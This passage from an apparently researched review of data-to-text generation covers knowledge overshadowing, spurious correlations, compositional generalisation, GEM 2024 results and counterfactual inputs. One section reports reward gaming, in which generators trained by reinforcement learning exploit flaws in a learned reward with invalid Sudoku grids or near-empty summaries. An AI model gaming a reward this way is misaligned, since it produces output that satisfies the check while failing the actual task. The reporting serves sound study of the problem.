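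To test the effect of frequency, the team fine-tuned several models on invented facts. Each training set contained one common kind of fact and one rare kind, with similar wording but different answers. The team measured how often the models gave the common answer to a rare question, even though the right answer was in the training data, and divided this by how often the models answered the common questions correctly. For questions about where an event happened, this ratio ranged from 29 to 51 per cent when common facts outnumbered rare ones by 10 to 1, and from 60 to 76 per cent at 100 to 1.

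Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial sequences and fitted the formula

R = α log(P / P₀)

where R is the same rate, P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same amount to R. The formula can't hold indefinitely, and in the 2024 experiments with artificial sequences two models had already reached 100 per cent at a ratio of 100 to 1.

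The 2025 paper found a similar relationship with length. A model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un. Only the word "singer" distinguishes this prompt from one about famous politicians. Such errors are more frequent when the shared wording is longer relative to the distinguishing part.

Both papers also report more errors in larger models. The 2024 evidence is weak because most of it compares different model families. Within one family, Pythia, the average rate on artificial sequences was 77 per cent for the smallest model and 82 per cent for one more than 17 times its size, with little change in between.

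Overtime games look vulnerable by these measures. If 10 of 5,000 training games go to overtime, other games outnumber them 499 to 1, and only one of the hundreds of values in a game's record may distinguish them. But these experiments tested recall in question answering, whereas a data-to-text system receives the facts as input. The measured rates therefore do not apply to it, although the same tendency may.

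### Sentence form, subject and style

A model can also learn to associate the grammar of a prompt with its subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia, using one grammatical pattern for each type of fact. Facts about countries used sentences like "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The team then put the same facts into a pattern from another type, such as the genre of a book or film. All the patterns were deliberately vague, so changing the wording should have made little difference.

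| Model size | Accuracy with the usual pattern | Accuracy with another type's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Replacing key words with their opposites, while keeping the usual pattern, left accuracy at 0.90 or above, so the models relied little on what those words meant. Filling the same grammatical pattern with random words cut accuracy to 0.24 or less, so grammar alone was not enough to keep accuracy high.

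Giving every type of fact a single pattern creates a much stronger correlation than most real training data would contain. The team also tested models it had not trained, with mixed results. On one task, classifying texts as positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 0.85 to 0.48 when the prompt used a pattern from another task. Llama-4-Maverick, a larger model from Meta, scored 0.33 both times.

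These tests covered fact completion and classification. The closest risk in data-to-text generation involves a model fine-tuned with one fixed instruction for weather records and another for hockey results. Its forecasts might get worse if a client rewords the weather instruction to resemble the hockey one.

An article's content can interfere with an instruction about headline length. Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, trained a model to write short or long headlines on request. In the training data, long articles tended to have long headlines, and certain topics and outlets were associated with one length or the other. The model produced the requested length 89.6 per cent of the time when that length matched the original headline's, but only 64.1 per cent of the time when the team requested the other length for the same articles. Some articles may be hard to sum up in a few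 words, but the gap is large for such a simple instruction.

### Shortcuts in a learned reward

Developers can also train a generator by reinforcement learning. The generator writes a text, a second network gives it a score called a reward, and training makes texts with high rewards more likely. The reward network learns to score texts from examples that people have rated or labelled, and it can learn a shortcut from those examples.

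*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. A valid grid has 81 cells, with no number repeated in any row, column or three-by-three box. The generator received between 36 and 80 cells and had to write the rest.

The team trained the reward network on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids. In 99.9 per cent of the invalid grids, at least one number was repeated among the last nine. This never happens in a valid grid, so the reward network could score almost every example correctly from the last nine numbers alone. It was 99.9 per cent accurate on test grids from the same source.

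The generator then learned to avoid repetition in the last nine numbers. The table shows its output during the first 1,500 training steps, with the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Last nine numbers | Valid grids | Invalid grids |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 9,638 (reward 0.999) | 123,645 (reward 0.983) |
| Repetition | 0 | 13,053 (reward 0.670) |

Of the grids without repetition, 92.8 per cent were invalid, but their average reward was almost as high as that of the valid grids. The reward network's accuracy figure was correct for its test data, but that data included very few grids with nine different numbers at the end and a mistake elsewhere. The generator soon produced almost only grids of this kind.

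A generator that imitates reference texts reproduces a shortcut about as often as it appears in the training data, whereas reinforcement learning can make the shortcut dominate the output. In another experiment, Pang and colleagues labelled 500,000 grids as valid, including 500 invalid ones, which were the only grids that ended in 7. A generator that simply imitated the 500,000 grids produced valid answers 74.7 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning with a reward network trained on the same labels, about 85 per cent of the answers ended in 7 and fewer than 15 per cent were valid. Even if an imitating generator always chose the most likely wording, a pattern found in one example in a thousand would not dominate its output.

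The same thing happened in a test with real text, where the generator had to summarise a group of news articles and the reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to them. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but more than 90 per cent of the generator's summaries ended up with two or fewer, so they contained almost nothing that the classifier could mark as unfaithful. A data-to-text system trained on a reward for faithfulness alone could likewise omit most of its input.

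In a translation test, experts had marked 98.3 per cent of ellipses ("...") as free of error, and after training, more than three-quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. The output of another run overused the word "conduct", in phrases such as "able to conduct the evidence".

A common safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward:

β × log(π(y | x) / p(y | x))

Here π is the generator during reinforcement learning, p is the version trained by imitation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages texts that the imitating version would rarely write. The ellipses spread despite it, and in a further translation test repetitive output persisted even with a large β. A strong penalty also limits how far the generator can improve on its references. Pang and colleagues consider new human ratings of the generator's latest texts effective, because they train the reward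 network to detect errors it currently misses. Collecting these ratings is expensive, and developers have to repeat it as the generator changes.

The experiments used small networks and did not start from tables of data. In the Sudoku tests, the team usually chose the β that gave the highest reward, to demonstrate the problem. The results show that reward gaming can happen under reasonable conditions, but not how common it is.

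### Breaking the correlation in the training data

Resampling, which means drawing some training examples more often than others, is one remedy for shortcuts learned from references. Each example gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of its outcome given the cue. In the basketball case, a home win gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and an away win gets 1/0.1, or 10. The 90 home wins then have a total weight of 100, as do the 10 away wins, so the home field no longer predicts the winner. But there are still only 10 different away wins, and the network can memorise them.

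Chai and colleagues tried resampling the training examples for a headline generator. Before resampling, a classifier could tell from the article whether the headline was short or long in 80 per cent of the examples. Afterwards, its accuracy was 52 per cent, close to chance. But the generator's success at producing the requested length rose only from 78 to 79 per cent, on a test set with equal numbers of short and long headlines. Chai and colleagues suggest that duplicated examples and errors in the estimated probabilities limited the improvement.

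Their other method adds new examples. A first model writes a headline of the opposite length for each article, a program discards those with the wrong length, and a second model trains on both the original and the new examples. This raised the success rate to 82.5 per cent, although it left more of the correlation in the data than resampling did. The variety of the examples evidently matters as well as their balance. But the program checks only length, so a false headline of the right length would go into the training data.

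Liu and colleagues generated new examples by rule, replacing one column name with another in both the formula and the sentence. They also restricted the network so that each part of a formula could interact only with the parts it belonged to. Together, these changes raised T5's consistency on the altered formulas from 41 to 71 per cent, with no loss on the ordinary ones. The restriction alone did not help T5.

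Some of the new sentences were unnatural because a rule that turns "the highest attendance" into "the highest assist" ignores meaning. When the researchers trained only on such examples, the BLEU score on the ordinary test fell from 30.4 to 27.2. They interpret this as a loss of fluency, though BLEU measures fluency only indirectly. For match reports, a developer could swap the two teams' scores and rewrite the reported result to match, turning a report of a home win into an accurate report of an away win.

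All these methods work best when the developer already suspects a particular cue. Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that reweighting is impractical for text generation in general, because someone would have to list every condition that might displace another. They instead look for neglected conditions in each prompt and adjust the word probabilities as the model writes, which reduced errors by 11.2 to 39.4 per cent in their tests.

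Wang and colleagues, citing other research, note that removing a cue can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the cue often points to the right answer. That matters less when a system writes from data. If a record has no score, the report should leave out the result, even in a league where the home team nearly always wins.

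## What happens when the domain, the relation or the combination of facts is new?

The input to a system trained to write basketball reports can be new in at least three ways. The domain is new if the records come from a hockey league. The relation is new if the basketball league adds a field such as "on loan from", which no training text expresses. The combination is new if a record contains only familiar facts but they never occurred together in training, or if it contains seven of them when no training record had more than three.

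A new relation requires the system to infer what its label means, while a new combination only requires it to join phrases it has already learned. A new domain usually brings new relations and combinations, along with different names, units and layouts. If quality drops when a developer moves a system from basketball to hockey, the developer can't tell from the drop alone which of these changes caused it.

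### Familiar facts in new combinations

In *SPOR*, Xu and Wang (2024) separated the effect of new combinations of facts from the effect of new facts. To do this, they kept only test inputs from WebNLG and a cleaned version of E2E in which every individual fact also occurred in the training data.

| Test | What the system has to do | A basketball example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Handle facts that never occurred together in training | A record with both overtime and attendance |
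| Productivity | Handle more facts than any training example had | Seven facts, after training on three or fewer |
| Order invariance | Stay faithful and keep a sensible order when the same facts arrive in a different order | The losing team comes first |
| Rule learnability | Copy from the input instead of recalling a specific training example | A new player is the Herons' top scorer |

The order test would detect a generator that always names the first team as the winner, and the copying test would detect one that writes "Ortiz" whenever "Herons" appears.

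For the systematicity test, Xu and Wang built two training sets around the same test inputs. Both contained every fact in those inputs, the same number of times in total. In the first set, no two of these facts ever shared an example. In the second, many of them did (1,969 pairs on WebNLG). The team also kept the frequency of each fact similar in the two sets, using the measure

D = 1 − Σ √(pₖ qₖ)

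where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of fact k in the two sets. D is zero when the shares are identical, and the team allowed it to reach 0.02 at most. If a model then does worse after training on the first set, the rarity of the individual facts can't be the reason.

The productivity test has a similar design. One training set contained only examples with up to three facts, and the other also included longer ones. On WebNLG, for instance, each set had 1,352 facts in total, spread over 681 examples in the short set and 274 in the mixed one.

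The table shows how many points each model lost on PARENT, a score that compares a text with both its source table and its reference. Most scores were between 50 and 71 out of 100, and each is an average of three training runs.

| Model | New combinations, WebNLG | New combinations, E2E | More facts, WebNLG | More facts, E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.40 | 3.57 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| BART-large | 0.36 | 2.14 | 1.59 | 0.39 |
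| GPT-2-large | 0.95 | 1.13 | 2.48 | 5.08 |
| T5-11b | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.22 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.82 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.31 | 2.07 | 1.01 | 1.58 |

Every model lost some performance in every test, and Xu and Wang conclude that even the larger ones remain deficient. But the losses from new combinations on WebNLG were tiny, and only GPT-2-large's was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The losses on E2E were larger, although that test had only 156 inputs.

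Length may also explain some of the loss. The training examples with combined facts were longer on average than those without (2.5 facts against 2.0 on WebNLG, and 5.1 against 4.0 on E2E), so a model trained on them was exposed to longer texts as well as to combined facts.

Longer training examples seem to help. When Xu and Wang raised the limit on training examples from three facts to five, most models lost less, and no model lost more than 0.64 points on E2E. A developer who expects long records can reduce this problem by including some in the training data. Even with an average loss of one point, a few texts could contain serious mistakes, because PARENT measures overall quality and doesn't count false statements.

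### Familiar and newly collected facts in the GEM 2024 task

The GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) initiative runs shared tasks, in which research teams apply their systems to the same inputs. Its 2024 task tested systems on new facts and new relations together. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports how people and language models rated the results.

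Half of the inputs came from WebNLG, whose triples are taken from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The organisers collected the other half from Wikidata, a separate database with its own names for relations. Each input had between two and seven triples. The organisers prepared three versions of every input:

| Version | How the organisers made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Kept the true facts | Barack Obama, birth year, 1961 |
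| Counterfactual | Swapped in another real entity of the same kind | Lady Gaga, birth year, 1961 |
| Fictional | Had a language model invent names and values | Wonyer Lator, birth year, 4397 |

This gave six test sets, and the evaluation used 180 inputs from each. At least two people rated every text from 1 to 7 for grammar, fluency, "no omissions" (the text contained all the information in the input) and "no additions" (the text contained only information from the input).

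These are the people's average scores for "no additions" in English. "Familiar" means triples from WebNLG, and "new" means the Wikidata triples.

| System | Main components | Familiar, factual | Familiar, counterfactual | Familiar, fictional | New, factual | New, counterfactual | New, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules and Mixtral-8x7B with retrieval | 5.61 | 5.14 | 5.76 | 6.15 | 5.53 | 5.76 |
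| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules and two stages of Mistral-7B | 5.59 | 5.38 | 5.47 | 6.05 | 5.71 | 5.39 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 5.56 | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.48 | 5.08 | 5.16 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.41 | 5.41 | 5.60 | 5.14 | 4.96 | 4.90 |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned Llama2-7B | 4.85 | 4.62 | 4.44 | 4.97 | 4.37 | 4.13 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules and a small paraphrasing model | 4.85 | 4.27 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 3.85 | 4.09 |
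| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 and GPT-4 | 5.82 | 5.29 | 5.73 | – | – | – |

Four LLM judges (large language models prompted to score a text) rated the same outputs with the same instructions. The next table averages the scores across the three versions of each input.

| System | People, familiar | People, new | Judges, familiar | Judges, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.50 | 5.81 | 6.75 | 6.86 |
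| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.48 | 5.72 | 6.84 | 6.83 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.38 | 5.24 | 6.79 | 6.68 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.47 | 5.00 | 6.82 | 6.65 |
| OSU CompLing | 4.64 | 4.49 | 6.62 | 6.57 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.50 | 4.12 | 6.26 | 5.58 |

On the new triples, ratings from both people and judges fell most for the two systems that generate sentences mainly by hand-written rules. Ratings for the other systems changed little, though people rated SaarLST and DipInfo-UniTo higher. The scores for "no omissions" followed the same pattern. For example, SaarLST's score rose from 5.75 to 6.03, and RDFpyrealb's fell from 5.72 to 5.42.

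The Spanish results are similar, though only three teams took part. DCU-NLG-Small fell from 4.75 to 4.12 on "no additions", while the two systems built on fine-tuned language models each fell by 0.17.

Changing the names had a different effect. RDFpyrealb scored the same on factual and counterfactual versions of the familiar triples and slightly better on the fictional ones. A rule that writes "X was born in Y" works equally well whether X is Barack Obama or the fictional Wonyer Lator. Every other system scored lower on counterfactual triples than on factual ones, perhaps because the input conflicted with what its language model had learned.

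### Were the two halves of the test equally hard?

SaarLST may have improved because the new triples were easier to write about, so its improvement is not good evidence that novelty does no harm. The organisers had people rate human-written texts only for the familiar factual inputs, so there are no such ratings from which to judge how hard the new ones were. They also tested the differences between systems on each half, but not the change from one half to the other.

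Comparing systems avoids part of this problem, because they all received the same inputs. The rule-based RDFpyrealb was 0.03 points behind SaarLST on the familiar triples but 0.81 behind on the new ones. Even if the new half was easier overall, RDFpyrealb handled it much less well than SaarLST did.

Clumsy prose probably accounts for some of that gap. RDFpyrealb had the lowest scores for grammar, and they fell from 4.69 to 4.18 on the new triples. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that awkward sentences also lowered the human ratings for accuracy. The LLM judges, whose accuracy scores depended less on grammar, took only 0.17 points off RDFpyrealb for additions, while the human raters took off 0.47. However, the LLM judges gave so many top marks that their scores could show little difference between good systems.

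Another explanation, from Sedoc and colleagues, is that the language models held up because they had already seen Wikipedia text about most of the new facts. The fictional inputs allow a rough check, since no model could have read about Wonyer Lator. On factual inputs, SaarLST scored 0.54 points higher for new triples than for familiar ones, and DipInfo-UniTo 0.46 higher. On fictional inputs, SaarLST scored the same for both, and DipInfo-UniTo scored 0.08 lower for new triples. These results fit that explanation.

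Both systems also did better on the new triples when the inputs were counterfactual, by 0.39 and 0.33 points, although the statements were false and the models can't have read them. Familiarity with the names, or with the usual way of describing such people and places, might still have helped, as might easier inputs.

The familiar half was an imperfect baseline too. WebNLG's test inputs and their human-written texts had been online for years, and the organisers assume that the language models had trained on them. This should have helped the models on the familiar factual inputs. That they did as well or better on the new ones is therefore more impressive, or suggests that the new inputs were even easier.

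These ratings are not error rates. The human-written texts scored 5.05 for "no additions", below RDFpyrealb's 5.41 on the same inputs, even though human texts had been in the first or second group in the WebNLG evaluations of 2017, 2020 and 2023. The organisers note that raters may judge each text against the best ones they see, so a 5 in 2024 may not mean the same as a 5 in 2020.

### Relations without a rule

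RDFpyrealb coped with invented names but not with Wikidata's triples, so its weak point is probably the relations. A programmer can write one rule for "birth year" and use it for any person, but the rule is of no use for a relation that nobody anticipated. Relation labels are also short and ambiguous. The prompt that Sedoc and colleagues print as an example for the LLM judges contains these facts about Marcus Aurelius, together with a text to be scored:

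| Triple | Wording in the text |
|---|---|
| Marcus Aurelius, student of, Alexander of Cotiaeum | "he supervised Alexander of Cotiaeum" |
| Marcus Aurelius, position held, Roman emperor | "He plays in Roman emperor" |

The first phrase reverses teacher and pupil, and the second reads like a description of a footballer's position on the field. The paper doesn't identify the system, so the cause is uncertain, but a program that matches a new label to the nearest familiar one would make this kind of mistake. The mistake would also be systematic, because the program would use "play in" for the office of every emperor, judge and minister in the data.

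One possible remedy is to have a language model write the missing rules before the system goes into use. A developer could read and test these rules, and the finished program would still copy names and numbers straight from the data. But a rule can be wrong for every input it applies to, and the program still could not express a relation that first appears after the rules are written. It would need a fallback, such as leaving the fact out, alerting an editor, or passing it to a language model to put into words.

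Using a model to paraphrase the output of rules risks adding content that isn't in the data. DCU-NLG-Small, which used a small model in this way, scored higher than RDFpyrealb for grammar on the familiar triples (5.30 compared with 4.69), but almost a full point lower for "no additions". The two programs used different rules, so the paraphrasing may not account for the whole difference.

DipInfo-UniTo uses a pipeline that splits the input into parts, generates text for each part and then combines the results, so the generating stage always gets a short input. DCU-NLG-PBN fine-tuned a model from the same Mistral-7B family to write the whole text in one step. The two systems scored almost the same on the familiar triples (5.48 and 5.38), but DipInfo-UniTo was almost half a point ahead on the new ones. This suggests that splitting helps with new material, though the teams also trained and prompted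 their models differently.

### Five new subject areas

All the inputs so far have been short lists of facts. Kasner and Dušek (2024) built a harder test, QUINTD-1, from public data on five subjects. A system has to describe entities from Wikidata, summarise ice hockey games, write five-day weather forecasts, describe mobile phones, and caption charts of health data. The test has no reference texts, so developers can't train on human examples from these areas.

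According to Song and colleagues, Kasner and Dušek found at least one factual or semantic error in 76 to 86 per cent of the texts written by several open models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and the first Mistral. Those models are now several generations old. Song and colleagues repeated the test with newer ones, which they either prompted directly or fine-tuned on about 40,000 pairs from WebNLG.

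They also tried distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from texts written by a larger "teacher". In the table below, the teacher is Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on WebNLG, and the figures are average errors per text, as marked by GPT-5.1.

| Model and method | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
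| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

On Wikidata, 33 per cent of the texts from the prompted 32-billion-parameter model had at least one error, compared with 8 per cent after fine-tuning. For the small model, the share was 46 per cent with prompting, 26 per cent with fine-tuning and 10 per cent with distillation. These figures are much lower than Kasner and Dušek's, but they come from one of the easiest of the five areas and from a different judge. When Gemini-2.5-Pro marked the same texts, it found errors in 24 per cent of the distilled model's texts instead of 10 per cent.

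Fine-tuning on WebNLG helped the large model in every area except phones, but it made the small one worse in every area except Wikidata, whose short lists of facts look most like the training data. Size also mattered in a second model family, Gemma 3. The 27-billion-parameter version improved in all five areas, while the 1-billion version got worse in four.

After fine-tuning, the small Qwen model's average weather forecast grew from 126 tokens to 767, and its average phone description from 122 to 776. The model seems to have learned to mention everything, because WebNLG's references are supposed to express every triple in the input. This habit would suit the training distribution, where an input may have five triples, but not a weather record, which has thousands of tokens and needs a summary. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation.

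The longer texts also explain part of the rise in errors, from six per forecast to 17 after fine-tuning. Errors per 100 tokens fell from 4.8 to about 2.2, but a reader who has to use the whole forecast is still worse off.

Weather was the hardest domain for almost every model. The readings come at intervals of several hours, and the system has to turn them into a description of each day. In a sample forecast for Goulding, Florida, a distilled model gave 7.46°C and overcast skies for 4 January. The record has those values for 6 p.m. on 3 January, and a clear sky at noon on the 4th. The model had apparently treated the evening reading as the next day's weather.

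### Making a new subject familiar

The distilled model had an advantage over the fine-tuned one because it had been trained on examples from the new domains, which were therefore not entirely new to it. Song and colleagues took 100 unlabelled records from each domain, separate from the test records, and had the teacher model write the texts, so no person had to write any.

They then multiplied the records by selecting parts of them. A hockey record has eight blocks of information, each of which can be kept or left out. Apart from the empty selection, that gives

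2⁸ − 1 = 255

versions of each record, or 25,500 from the original 100. In the distilled model shown above, the training data also included versions in which the team had swapped or altered some of the values. The student therefore saw the same kinds of fact in many combinations and numbers, much as the SPOR results would recommend.

This worked better than collecting more records, except on weather. With 500 real records per area and no extra versions, the student made 0.26 errors per text on Wikidata and 1.12 on charts, compared with 0.10 and 0.36 for the expanded set of 100. On weather, it made 2.79 errors with the 500 real records and 4.47 with the expanded set. Selecting parts of the weather records without altering any values reduced errors to 2.01, so the altered values may have done more harm than good there.

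A model can also get a low error count by saying very little, because the judges did not count omissions as errors. When the team fine-tuned the large model on E2E's restaurant descriptions instead of WebNLG, the model made no errors on ice hockey. But it scored only 2.56 out of 5 for covering the important content, compared with 3.99 for the WebNLG version. Song and colleagues therefore checked the distilled models for coverage too. These models scored close to the best teachers and above the other small models, so they had not become more accurate by leaving things out.

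Three of the researchers also marked errors by hand in the texts that the best distilled model and the best teacher for each area generated from 60 inputs.

| Method | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large teacher | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| Small model, prompted | 1.11 | 1.50 | 3.89 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Small model, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.92 | 4.47 | 3.42 | 2.03 | 1.94 |
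| Small model, distilled | 0.56 | 0.22 | 1.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The researchers chose inputs likely to produce errors, so these numbers don't estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use. They confirm that distillation beat the other two methods for small models in every area. The student did better than its teacher on hockey, phones and charts, and worse on Wikidata and weather.

For phones, Song and colleagues got better results from a teacher that had not been trained on WebNLG, perhaps because the model had already learned a lot about phones and the extra training made it more likely to recite the data. Developers therefore can't assume that one teacher will suit every subject. The method also needs sample records in advance, so it can prepare a system for a hockey league that is about to be added, but not for a field that appears without warning in new data.

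## What happens when the data contradict what the model has learned about the world?

A language model that writes from data often has two sources for the same fact, the input and what it learned about the subject in training. Suppose Lena Ortiz spent ten seasons with the Herons and moved to the Foxes last month. Her name appears beside "Herons" thousands of times in the decade of basketball coverage used to train the model, but this week's record lists her under the Foxes. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict, where the context is the material in the prompt and the memory is what training has stored in the model's parameters.

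These conflicts are likely in news because reports are often written when something has changed, such as a head of government, a world record or the membership of an alliance. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) had three models answer questions from memory and compared the answers with the texts on which the questions were based. For news articles, 78 to 82 per cent of the answers conflicted with the text, compared with 15 to 33 per cent for one set of trivia questions. Many of the news answers were probably bad guesses rather than outdated knowledge, since questions about a single article often concern details that few other texts mention.

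### The first counterfactual test

Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, devised the factual, counterfactual and fictional versions that the GEM task later used. They took 70 groups of seven linked facts about people from Wikidata, made all three versions of each group, and had GPT-3.5 write a text for each of the resulting 210 groups.

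Crowd workers who checked the texts hardly agreed with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.016), so the researchers marked all 1,470 facts themselves.

| Version | Facts stated | Facts left out | Facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 |

The factual texts had the most contradictions, although the counterfactual texts should have had the most if the model had been replacing false facts with true ones. The number of faulty facts hardly changed between versions (19, 20 and 22 out of 490), but the model left out more facts when the names were unfamiliar. Only differences between the factual and fictional versions were statistically significant.

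Axelsson and Skantze also counted the texts that added information, and found 12 for the factual groups, 10 for the counterfactual and 9 for the fictional. The differences were not significant. In all three versions, the model tended to add that the person was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent. This looks more like a stock phrase from obituaries, similar to the sold-out crowd, than a fact the model had learned about anyone.

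### A larger test with Czech and Slovak facts

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka and colleagues ran a much larger version of the test in 2026. They used questions that native speakers had written about Czech and Slovak topics on Wikipedia to build 2,847 sets of one to nine triples, of which 1,023 were factual, 912 counterfactual and 912 fictional. Nine open-weight models described every set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany with about 25,000 speakers.

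An LLM judge, Kimi K3, scored each text's faithfulness from 1 to 5. These are the averages for inputs that existed in all three versions.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Counterfactual input lowered scores by 0.049 points before rounding. The output language had a much larger effect, with scores averaging 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian.

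One possible reason for the small penalty is that the models had not learned the facts. If a model never learned when a Czech battle took place, a false date does not contradict anything it has learned. When Kochelka and colleagues had the models label each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the two large models were right 52 and 54 per cent of the time. The small ones were right 33 to 36 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

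The team therefore also grouped the texts by the label the model itself had given the input. The large models still scored almost the same on inputs they had labelled factual (4.94) and counterfactual (4.92). The medium models did slightly better on those labelled counterfactual. Only the small models did much worse on them, falling from 3.88 to 3.44.

The next table uses the same grouping. It shows the percentage of texts in which Kimi found each of four kinds of error.

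| Models | Model's own label for the input | Wrong language or format | Unsupported statement | Reversed relation | Wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Factual | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Large | Fictional | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Large | Counterfactual | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Medium | Factual | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Medium | Fictional | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Medium | Counterfactual | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
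| Small | Factual | 20.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Small | Fictional | 23.7 | 12.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Small | Counterfactual | 34.6 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Small and medium models made more unsupported statements about inputs they had labelled fictional or counterfactual. But the models did not contribute equal numbers of texts to each row. Tiny Aya, one of the three small models, labelled 78 per cent of all inputs fictional, compared with 1 and 20 per cent for the other two. The 12.8 per cent in the "small, fictional" row may therefore reflect Tiny Aya's behaviour more than the effect of implausible data.

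The team also tested a stronger prompt. The ordinary prompt already told the models to use only the given facts, and the new one added that they should treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false. The average score changed by −0.012, and nearly half of the texts were identical under both prompts. The score of Llama 4 Scout, a medium-sized model from Meta, fell by 0.188 points, while that of the small Gemma 4 E2B rose by 0.121. Kochelka and colleagues attribute the largest changes in individual scores to the formatting of Upper Sorbian texts.

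### How much of the penalty comes from the judge or the input?

A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, put the counterfactual penalty at 0.177, more than three times Kimi's estimate. Both scored the same texts, so the difference must come from the judges. They disagreed even more about unsupported statements. In texts that large models wrote from inputs they had labelled counterfactual, DeepSeek found such statements in 10.7 per cent of cases and Kimi in 0.7 per cent.

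To choose between the judges, the team scored 648 texts by hand. It used 540 of them to improve the judges' instructions and kept 108 for a separate check. Kimi's agreement with the human scores was the same on both samples (a weighted kappa of 0.71). DeepSeek's fell from 0.56 on the first to 0.35 on the second. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the human scores more closely than either, but was too expensive to run on more than 100,000 texts.

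Even the penalty measured with Kimi may come from its scoring. Relative to the human scores, Kimi overrated texts by 0.35 points on factual inputs but by only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. This 0.19-point difference is almost four times the penalty of 0.049. Subtracting one from the other would be wrong, because the hand-scored sample deliberately included many difficult texts, but the comparison leaves little firm evidence that the models themselves did worse on counterfactual inputs.

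An LLM judge can also have a context-memory conflict. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, give the example of a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache. A model correctly reported the passage's claim that most tooth pain can be treated at home, and repeated the advice about motor oil. GPT-4o, as judge, was only supposed to compare this answer with the expected "Yes", but it marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful. Warning the judge does not reliably fix this. When Kochelka and colleagues told DeepSeek which inputs were factual, counterfactual or fictional, its scores rose but its agreement with people fell.

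The inputs themselves may also lower scores. Random swapping can produce facts that nobody could put into a natural sentence, such as a national park named "the main railway station building in Prague". Counterfactual inputs lowered Kimi's fluency scores by 0.071 points, more than they lowered its faithfulness scores. The GEM 2024 results also suggest that the inputs matter, because the rule-based RDFpyrealb lost 0.18 points on the counterfactual versions of the new triples even though it has no learned knowledge for them to contradict.

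### Rare overrides behind a small average

Some individual errors are nevertheless hard to explain unless the models drew on memorised facts. One counterfactual input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. Its output also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, stating that he had not been born yet. Tiny Aya received a triple giving Austria's short name as "PIENAP" and wrote that Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is a country in the heart of Europe.

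Such cases are compatible with a small average penalty. If a model overrides the data in a share r of counterfactual inputs, and each override costs d points, then

average penalty = r × d

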